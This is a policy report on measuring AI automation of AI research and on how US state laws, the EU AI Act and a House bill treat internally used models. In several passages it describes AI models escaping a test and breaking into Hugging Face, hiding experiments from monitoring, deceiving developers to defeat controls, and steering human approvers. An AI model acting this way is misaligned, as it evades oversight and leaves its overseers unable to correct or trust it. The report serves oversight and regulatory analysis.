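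METR also uses a different baseline from Anthropic. Anthropic compares against the rate of progress without significant help from AI, while METR compares against 2024 and 2025, when researchers were already using coding assistants. METR's comparison may therefore understate how much AI has sped up research in total.

According to a summary by the science communication group Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. It also found that AI could not yet make major advances in the core of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life." Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Together, these findings suggest that Anthropic could cross an acceleration threshold while people still lead most of its research.

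Even with this much access, METR could not determine whether Anthropic was above or below a factor of two, because its confidence interval includes values well below and well above two. If a law had set its threshold at exactly two, neither a regulator with the same data nor Anthropic could have proved whether the company had crossed it.

### The missing evidence

Most of the evidence METR considered most informative is not public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It reported its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but it would also apply to much of what a regulator would want to know, and outsiders cannot tell how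 much of the material needed protection.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would therefore not have settled how to interpret it, but would have let other analysts try. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR planned to verify how much compute Anthropic allocates to safety, but the check was dropped partway through. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

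A true statement in Anthropic's August risk report could still give readers the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR, which had read the private version's estimate of just under two, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### The objection to benchmarks

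Salvaggio objects that METR's assessment relies on problems that fit on a test, and that METR doesn't identify the tests. A computer can check the answers to these problems. Developers now train models specifically to produce such answers through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded whenever a program confirms its answer. Better scores would then be the intended result of that training, and would not show that models had improved at other skills self-improvement needs, such as recognizing that a line of research has failed.

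METR's conclusion is narrower than the one Salvaggio attacks. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't claim that AI can do research alone. News coverage often left out that restriction. For example, Scripps News summarized its article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

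Training on verifiable answers doesn't fully explain the acceleration either. Salvaggio dates the spread of the method to early 2025, which is inside METR's baseline period, so its arrival alone would not make progress faster after October 2025, though heavier use since then might. The objection is strongest when people treat the ratio as a forecast. The benchmarks cover an important part of AI research, because much of the engineering has checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster. They measure little of the work where people still seem to matter most.

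Salvaggio also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to go public. METR says it took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's dependence on access is more serious, because a company that dislikes an assessment can decline the next one. A law guaranteeing access would remove that problem, and payment would then matter less.

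### Measures that companies could report

An assessment like METR's takes months and the company's cooperation, so it can't provide routine warnings. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed fourteen metrics. Four of them concern oversight, such as how often AI-generated work contains defects and how reliably monitoring catches misbehavior. The other ten help show how much of the research AI does.

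| Measure | How it could mislead | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Test answers leak into training data, and companies can leave out weak results | Companies, and outsiders for models they can use |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | The result depends on how skilled the people are | Companies and outside testers |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Better data and larger training runs also improve it | Companies; outsiders can estimate |
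| Staff estimates of time saved | Novelty inflates them, and habit lowers them | Companies |
| Staff reports of AI's role in major decisions | Researchers may play down AI's part | Companies |
| Software that tracks researchers' time | It misses thinking away from the screen | Companies |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Headcount may stay high until automation is complete | Companies; outsiders can count public profiles |
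| Division of compute among activities | Demand from customers also changes it | Companies; outsiders can estimate |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it | Companies |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules | Companies |

Companies hold almost all the data on automation. A company looking for customers or investors has a reason to make its models look like capable researchers, while one that expects regulation has a reason to make automation look smaller, a risk that Chan and colleagues mention. Companies now volunteer benchmark scores and speed-up figures, but they may report less impressive ones once a legal duty depends on them.

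Some measures are easier to manipulate than others. A company can change its permission list by adding an approval button that staff always press, and it can lower a survey result by rewording a question. Compute as a share of research spending is harder to distort because companies already account for research costs for budgets and taxes. It is also easy to report and reveals relatively little about a company's methods. But it is a poor measure of automation because it would also rise if a company bought more chips for a larger training run.

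Anthropic used a survey of its employees as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Many of the measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. Benchmarks and trials can give earlier warning, but it is hard to predict from a score when a company will hand the work to AI. Headcount may lag especially far behind. While people still do something that AI can't, their labor becomes more valuable, so a company may hire more of them until it needs none. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human task could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. The acceleration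 would follow from Amdahl's law, because the tasks left to people limit the overall speed.

Chan and colleagues therefore suggest using several measures together. If AI takes a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work also rise, that is more worrying than either change alone. They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly combining figures across the industry so that no company's numbers stand out. Combined figures would protect trade secrets but hide which company was furthest ahead.

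### A closed loop inside a low average

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the process by which companies delegate AI research to their own agents until no people are involved. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. AI already does most of the work, and AI monitors do most of the safety review. People still set the main directions and approve large training runs and releases.

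Companies have a strong incentive to keep automating. Anthropic reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing an approval step recovers some of that time, and a company that does so before its competitors gains a lead.

The argument for measuring handoff in more detail is that a company-wide average can hide a closed research loop. AI may lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the company's work. Such a loop would carry the risks of automated research from the start, such as a model with bad aims influencing its successors, but would barely change the average. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the automation level of each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

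They would add a measure of what agents can do with that freedom, starting with how much compute they can use without asking permission. An agent that makes code run faster on existing chips has much less power than one that designs new kinds of models and tests whether they are safe. They also want each company to list the decisions that only people may make. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

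Human approval may not mean much if the approver relies on the agent for information. In 86 percent of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have picked that option anyway, so it is unclear how much the agents influenced them. To test whether approvals are real, they suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among the genuine ones and report how many of the flawed ones people reject.

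### Whether staff understand the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would test human understanding more directly by having staff explain their research to independent auditors. An auditor might ask why the team trusted a result or what finding would have changed its mind.

An audit like this would detect when people approve AI-led work without understanding it, which automation figures do not show. A team that approves every experiment without following any of them would look well supervised on Epoch AI's scale but fail the audit, and adding approval steps would not help it pass.

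However, comprehension and automation are different. Staff might pass an audit because they follow every step of a closed loop that they don't lead. Another team might fail because the colleague who wrote its code by hand has left. Audits are also slow and need examiners who understand frontier research but don't work for the company. Examiners would have to sample, which makes audits more useful as a deterrent than as a warning. Audits also don't measure speed, so a laboratory could pass them all while progressing ten times faster than its regulators expected.

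### A laboratory with ten lines of research

A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ. A laboratory has ten lines of research of equal size, each with the six steps described earlier, from choosing a question to deciding what comes next. AI leads only the coding in nine of the lines and all six steps in the tenth, so it leads 9 + 6 = 15 of the 60 steps, or 25 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure for August.

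| Step | Lines in which AI leads it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Designing the experiment | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Writing the code | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Running the experiment | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Interpreting the result | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Deciding what comes next | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All steps | 15 of 60 | 25% |

Reporting each step separately is more informative than reporting only the total, but the table counts tasks by type, so it doesn't show whether AI closes the loop by leading every step in a single line of research. Another laboratory could have exactly the same table if AI led the choice of question in one line of research, the design of experiments in a second, and so on, without leading every step in any of them.

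The total is even less informative about whether a closed loop exists. One closed loop needs only 6 of the 60 steps, so it can exist when AI leads 10 percent of the work. But if people kept a single step in every line, AI could lead 50 of the 60 steps, or 83 percent, without closing any loop. Between those two figures, the total cannot show whether a loop exists. In a laboratory with a hundred lines, the range would start at 1 percent. Anthropic's 26 percent is therefore equally consistent with several closed loops and with none. Anthropic's finding that nothing ran fully autonomously doesn't settle the question, because AI can lead every step of a loop while a person supervises.

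A threshold based on the pace of progress would probably miss the loop too. If the steps that AI leads take almost no time, the nine ordinary lines run 6/5, or 1.2, times as fast as before. Suppose the closed loop runs only 3.3 times as fast, because its experiments still need machine time. If the laboratory's progress is the average across its ten lines, it has sped up by a factor of (9 × 1.2 + 3.3) / 10, or about 1.4. The loop would have to run more than nine times as fast to double the average, unless its discoveries also sped up the other lines.

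| Threshold or check | Does it detect the loop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of all research | No | AI leads 25 percent |
| Some research is fully autonomous | No | A person still supervises the tenth line |
| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | No | People still lead 45 steps |
| Anthropic: the rate of progress doubles | Probably not | The rate has risen by a factor of about 1.4 |
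| OpenAI: a model generation takes a fifth of the time | Probably not | The speed-up is far below five |
| Google DeepMind: AI could replace any research team | Perhaps | It depends on whether "any" means one team and whether AI could do without the supervisor |
| Flag for any line in which AI leads every step | Yes | The tenth line meets the definition |
| Comprehension audit of three lines chosen at random | Sometimes | There is a 30 percent chance of choosing the tenth line, and its staff might pass |

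Only the flag reliably picks out the tenth line, and a company could avoid being flagged without changing its research. If the laboratory merged its ninth and tenth lines into one program, AI would lead 7 of the 12 steps and the program would not be flagged. A company could also have a person approve one step in each line and call that step human-led. A rule that used the flag would need a definition of a line of research that the company could not redraw, and an inspector who could trace a result through the records to see who chose each step.

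The flag would also catch loops that hardly matter. If the tenth line only tunes code to run faster on a fixed set of chips, its agents have little room to cause harm. The laboratory would be much more dangerous, at the same 25 percent, if those agents could launch training runs for the next model.

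## What the laws in force require

None of the four main laws on frontier AI requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act are general safety laws for the most capable models. They matter for automated research because each applies, or may apply, to models that only a company's own staff use. As of early December 2026, regulators can enforce the Californian and European laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does part of Illinois's.

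In April 2025, before any of the three states had passed its law, Stix and colleagues warned that a company may gain a lead that keeps growing if it uses its best system to do the work of its own researchers, who are its scarcest staff. The company would then have less reason to release the system at all.

They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that under most of them, a regulator could argue that "deploy" means more than public release, so the rules already covered internal use. The three states ruled out that argument by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and wrote separate duties for internal use.

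### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unreleased models count, because the threshold depends only on training. Most duties concerning internal use apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

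A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, three of which concern internal models. One is how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally." Another is how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The broadest is "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

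The company decides its approach to each topic, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law thus makes some of the companies' promises binding, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal purposes.

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and reports to the office in writing. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* predicted that companies would probably report some details about automation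 under laws like this one. The statute doesn't require those details, though companies may include them.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a summary needs to contain. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. In that incident, a model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If an internal model corrupted its successor and the successor later caused such a disaster, the definition would probably apply, because it covers the "use" of one model that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", which could be a different one. But the definition leaves out two of the main worries about automated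 research, progress that outpaces regulators and a gradual loss of understanding among a company's staff, because neither is a single incident.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must include whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The most relevant other category is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

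The reporting threshold is high, as a July 2026 incident shows, in which OpenAI models that had escaped a test broke into Hugging Face. Published accounts describe no injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so a company in that position could argue that it had nothing to report. The state could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape, but it would still have to show both that the models deceived the developer and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

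The law also protects whistleblowers. A company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities, or a suitable person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who saw agents take over a whole line of work might be the first to notice a problem but not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that researcher for reporting a violation of SB 53, but this helps less with automated research, which could be dangerous without breaking any rule.

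The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation for a company that counts as large. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These recommendations need not cover the terms on internal use. Separate proposals in California would cap or pause some self-improving AI.

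### What New York and Illinois add

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Both states copied most of California's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds, and its duty to address catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws differ mainly in deadlines and checks.

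| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or one the company sets | Every three months, or one the state accepts | Every three months, or one the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
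| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for enforcing most of these duties, though the attorney general sues for the largest fines. A large developer must file a statement with that office to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it would not cover an internal model that a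 company develops and runs entirely elsewhere.

Two of the office's powers could matter for automated research. It can share the summaries on internal use with other government bodies, while California's law allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees. It can also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. New York might therefore be able to require figures on research automation without a new law, though a company could challenge such a rule in court.

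Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, and can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises and may forbid note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

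The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The audit can't determine whether automated research is safe, but it could reveal that the company skipped a review it had promised. The audit also covers the duty to send summaries on internal use, so the state would at least learn if the company had not sent them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that registration and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, while the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027. If so, companies would have to give Illinois summaries of their risk assessments for a year before they had to publish the framework that describes how they make those assessments. In practice, large developers will already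 have a framework because the other two states require one.

Federal law could override the state laws. Wiley Rein says New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. But Congress has not passed an equivalent law, and a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect.

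### When the EU AI Act covers an internal model

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. A company's duties for such a model depend on its "placing on the market", defined as the first time someone makes the model available in the EU. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

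A model that a company never supplies to anyone could still fall within this definition. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include some internal processes alongside downloads, apps and chatbots. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these internal processes as ones "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or ones that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to build its next product could fit that description, because the product would not exist without the research. The company could answer that the model is only a research tool and that its customers use something else. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

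The Act might cover internal use in a second way, which Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Their argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the tools and interfaces that make it usable. Under the Act, putting a system "into service" includes supplying it for the company's own use. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Research agents are systems in this sense because they need access to code, tools and computers. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies, at least in the EU.

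Three exemptions for research complicate this reading:

- **Article 3(63)** leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market, in the wording reproduced by Open Future (2025).
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development that come before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.
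- **Article 2(6)** exempts models and systems built and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.

The exemptions in Articles 3(63) and 2(8) end when a model reaches the market. If internal use can count as reaching the market, they end when the company starts to rely on the model for its work. Otherwise, a company could run its research with an unreleased model for years and keep the exemptions. Article 2(6) has no such end point, but Kwon and Casper argue that it is meant for cases such as models that scientists build with deliberate flaws to study safety. In their view, using AI to speed up the development of commercial products should not qualify. They draw on Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the most detailed analysis of these provisions. Pistillo, who also co-wrote the 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues, still calls the Act's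 coverage of internal use an open question.

### The EU's notification duty and Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. The model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite the compute, but the Commission decides.

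For automated research, this duty could provide the earliest warning under any of the four laws, because it can apply before training ends. But one passage in the Commission's FAQ requires notice from companies "when developing a model with systemic risk", while another refers to models "to be placed on the EU market." A company that never planned to release a model could use the second passage to argue that it owed no notice.

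Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, which experts drafted with input from industry and which the Commission received in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way. Pistillo notes that the Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. None of the three state laws mentions such capabilities. Under the Code, signatories must also always assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement as a possible cause.

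The Code comes close to requiring disclosure of automated research. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, a Model Report describing how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models." The report would therefore have to say if the company had used the model to design others. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's general description of its safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents, which the Code requires throughout a model's life.

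The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. For the year before that, it treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while a first violation in California or New York would cost it at most $1 million.

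### Undefined terms, self-assessment and snapshots

In an analysis published in January 2026, as California's law took effect, Kwon and Casper noted that neither California nor New York defines "extensively" in the duty to review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The word could refer to how long staff use the model, how many tasks it does, or how much the company relies on the results, and a company could describe months of constant use as testing. Illinois later copied the phrase, also without defining it.

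The duty to send periodic summaries applies to all internal use, extensive or not, which narrows the gap. But the summaries cover "any assessment" that exists, and a company that never decided its use had become extensive might never carry out a review to summarize.

A second problem is that the laws rely on the company's own judgment. In all three states, the company sets the thresholds for calling a model dangerous and decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Signatories of the EU's Code also define their own levels of risk. They must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" their earlier case for safety, so they can treat each of many small changes as too minor to require an update.

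Reports can also miss changes made between them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, though no single change was large enough to require a report. A company can also copy an assessed model and adapt each copy to different work. Automated research makes this problem worse, since its purpose is to change models quickly. Even reports every three months could miss a whole generation of models if progress became several times faster.

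Finally, the states receive conclusions without the supporting evidence, and regulators cannot independently check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans before testing begins. Illinois's audit, which came after their paper, partly addresses this objection, but auditors visit once a year and check compliance rather than the models themselves.

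In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions that companies should answer about their internal models. Some would reveal much about automation, such as how long models typically work without human steering, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to the frontier training process is reviewed by a human expert. They suggest giving the sensitive answers to regulators or auditors and publishing only summaries. They also suggest reporting test scores every 90 days or at each major update, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that a company may fear giving a regulator reasons to object, and that confidentiality can't remove this risk.

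Kwon and Casper do not recommend a single solution. Rules could apply based on how a company uses a system, such as whether it relies on the system's work or lets it use sensitive infrastructure. These criteria fit the danger well, but a regulator would depend on the company to report whether a system meets them. A rule based on the computing power used to run an internal model would be easier to verify, but could catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Companies could also keep continuous records for inspectors, which would cover the time between reports but cost more and require regulators who can understand them.

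### Six months with an unreleased model

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue uses an unreleased model to run its research from January 1 to June 30, 2027, without incident. The model chooses the questions, carries out the experiments and decides what to try next. Its training used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and passed the EU's threshold on October 1, 2026. Staff use the model in offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Paris. The company has signed the Code of Practice and has told California, New York and Illinois that it will send summaries every three months.

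| Law | Who receives a report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | About March 31 and June 30 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| RAISE Act | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Before January 1, then about March 31 and June 30 | The company's registration, then the same kind of summaries |
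| SB 315 | Illinois's emergency management agency | Before January 1, then about March 31 and June 30 | The company's registration, then the same kind of summaries |
| EU AI Act, if internal use counts as reaching the market | The EU's AI Office | By October 15, 2026, or earlier if the company knew the run would pass the threshold; Model Report when the research use begins | Notice that the model exists, then how the company uses it, including to develop other models |
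| EU AI Act, if internal use does not count | Probably nobody | Not before release | Nothing about this model |

The company would have to disclose that it used the model to develop other models only in the EU's Model Report, which it might not have to produce. The state summaries could omit this and still be accurate. For example, the company could write that it had assessed whether its models might evade control, found the risk low and kept its safeguards in place. A regulator reading that summary would not know whether people or AI had chosen the experiments.

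The public would learn even less, because the company must publish its framework but need not publish a transparency report on the model until it gives a third party access for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois would cover the safety staff who assess the model, but probably not most of the researchers whose work the model had taken over.

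The reporting schedule also affects when states find out. If the company had told California it would report once a year, and this counted as reasonable, all six months could pass before its first summary. New York and Illinois would have to agree to such a schedule. Even with reports every three months, if the company gave the model permission on April 1, just after the first summary, to launch large training runs, no state would hear of it until the end of June.

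Suppose that on the morning of April 12, staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its experiments from the company's monitoring system. If they conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must tell New York and Illinois by the morning of April 15 and California by April 27. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Code of Practice requires a report to the AI Office if the incident is serious and the Act covers the model. But if the company concludes that the deception had little effect on catastrophic risk, it does not have to file an incident report with the states. Its next summary might mention the episode if a risk assessment had covered it.

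On July 1 the company releases a new model that the unreleased one designed. It must now publish a transparency report with the new model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, but the states do not require it to say who or what did the research. The EU's Model Report would cover how the company has used the new model, so it might not describe the unreleased model's work. However, the company must keep technical documentation that includes details of the development process, which the AI Office can request. The office could therefore find out how the company built the model, but only after the six months were over.

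## The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let federal evaluators ask companies about handing their research to unreleased models. A company could do this for six months without telling any regulator and still comply with all three state laws. The bill would not restrict anything, and a company could avoid the questions by declining federal testing.

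George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 10180 on August 27, 2026, with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, as co-sponsor. It went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026). *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on the bill tracker PolicyRisk, lists no votes or further co-sponsors. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the current session on January 3, 2027.

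Whitesides argued that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating AI development, according to his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The announcement cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

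### What the bill would change

CAISI, which tests advanced models for the government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Companies sign agreements, called memorandums of understanding, that let its staff test a model before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require NIST's director to assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. It would also forbid the director to sign a testing agreement for a frontier system unless the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to develop that system, and the test covered the system's own ability to do AI research.

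The bill gives three examples of what evaluators could request:

- any measure of AI's role that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI did "without human review"
- a description of how the company made that estimate

These are only examples, so evaluators could ask for more. Combining company figures with test results would be useful. If a model did well on research tasks but its developer reported little automation, either the developer could soon automate much more or its figures were too low.

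The director would decide which systems count as frontier, and the bill does not define "human review". Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 experiments while developing a model, and a person approves every launch but reads only 40 of the results. The company could honestly report that AI did nothing without human review, because someone approved each experiment, or that it did 96 percent without review, because nobody checked the other 960 results. Evaluators would therefore learn more from the company's description of its method than from its estimate. To compare companies, CAISI would have to give them all the same definition, which the bill allows but does not require.

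### Whether a company could refuse

A company could refuse the disclosure clause. Harrigan's office stressed in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the bill "creates no new regulatory mandates" and keeps work with NIST voluntary. The bill binds NIST, which could not offer a test without the clause. If a company would not accept it, the government would also lose the chance to test whether the company's model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That risk is small for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish figures on automation, but larger for a company that has something to hide.

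The bill has no penalties. If a company signed an agreement and then gave answers with little detail, NIST could stop testing its models, but a memorandum of understanding is usually not an enforceable contract. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime. That would deter companies from inventing figures, but it would not stop them from choosing the most flattering method.

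Federal testing may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In August 2026, a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) complained that the Commerce Department had used a rarely invoked power in June to issue a suspension order to Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a December 4 survey of federal bills, describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. A company that needs the administration's goodwill might find it hard to refuse a test. But the administration could drop that pressure at any time.

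Only the director would be sure to see the answers. The bill does not require NIST to publish them, pass them to Congress or share them with other agencies, and federal public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Test results may also stay private. In a June 26 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

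The questions would also come late, because they concern the development of a model that is about to be released. If the company in the earlier example had asked CAISI to test the successor that its unreleased model designed, evaluators could have learned where the successor came from, but only at the end of the six months. If the company had released nothing, evaluators might never have had reason to ask. The bill would not have provided warning of the July break-in either, because it does not require incident reporting.

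### The mandatory rule that never took effect

The Commerce Department had proposed a compulsory system two years earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes a rule that would have required developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the department. The reports would have covered development activities, cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The bureau had already run a pilot survey, and it based the rule on its long-standing power to survey the defense industry.

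A company could not have avoided these reports by declining a test. However, the announcement does not mention reporting how much of the development work AI did, so the rule might have produced detailed reports on each model but little information about automation. The Whitesides bill, by contrast, covers the right information but cannot compel anyone to provide it.

The rule grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it a rehash of earlier proposals, including the 2023 order, and said the administration had discovered it needed to redo something it had "hastily dismantled" (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). Federal testing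 under the new order remained voluntary.

### Moran's incident reports

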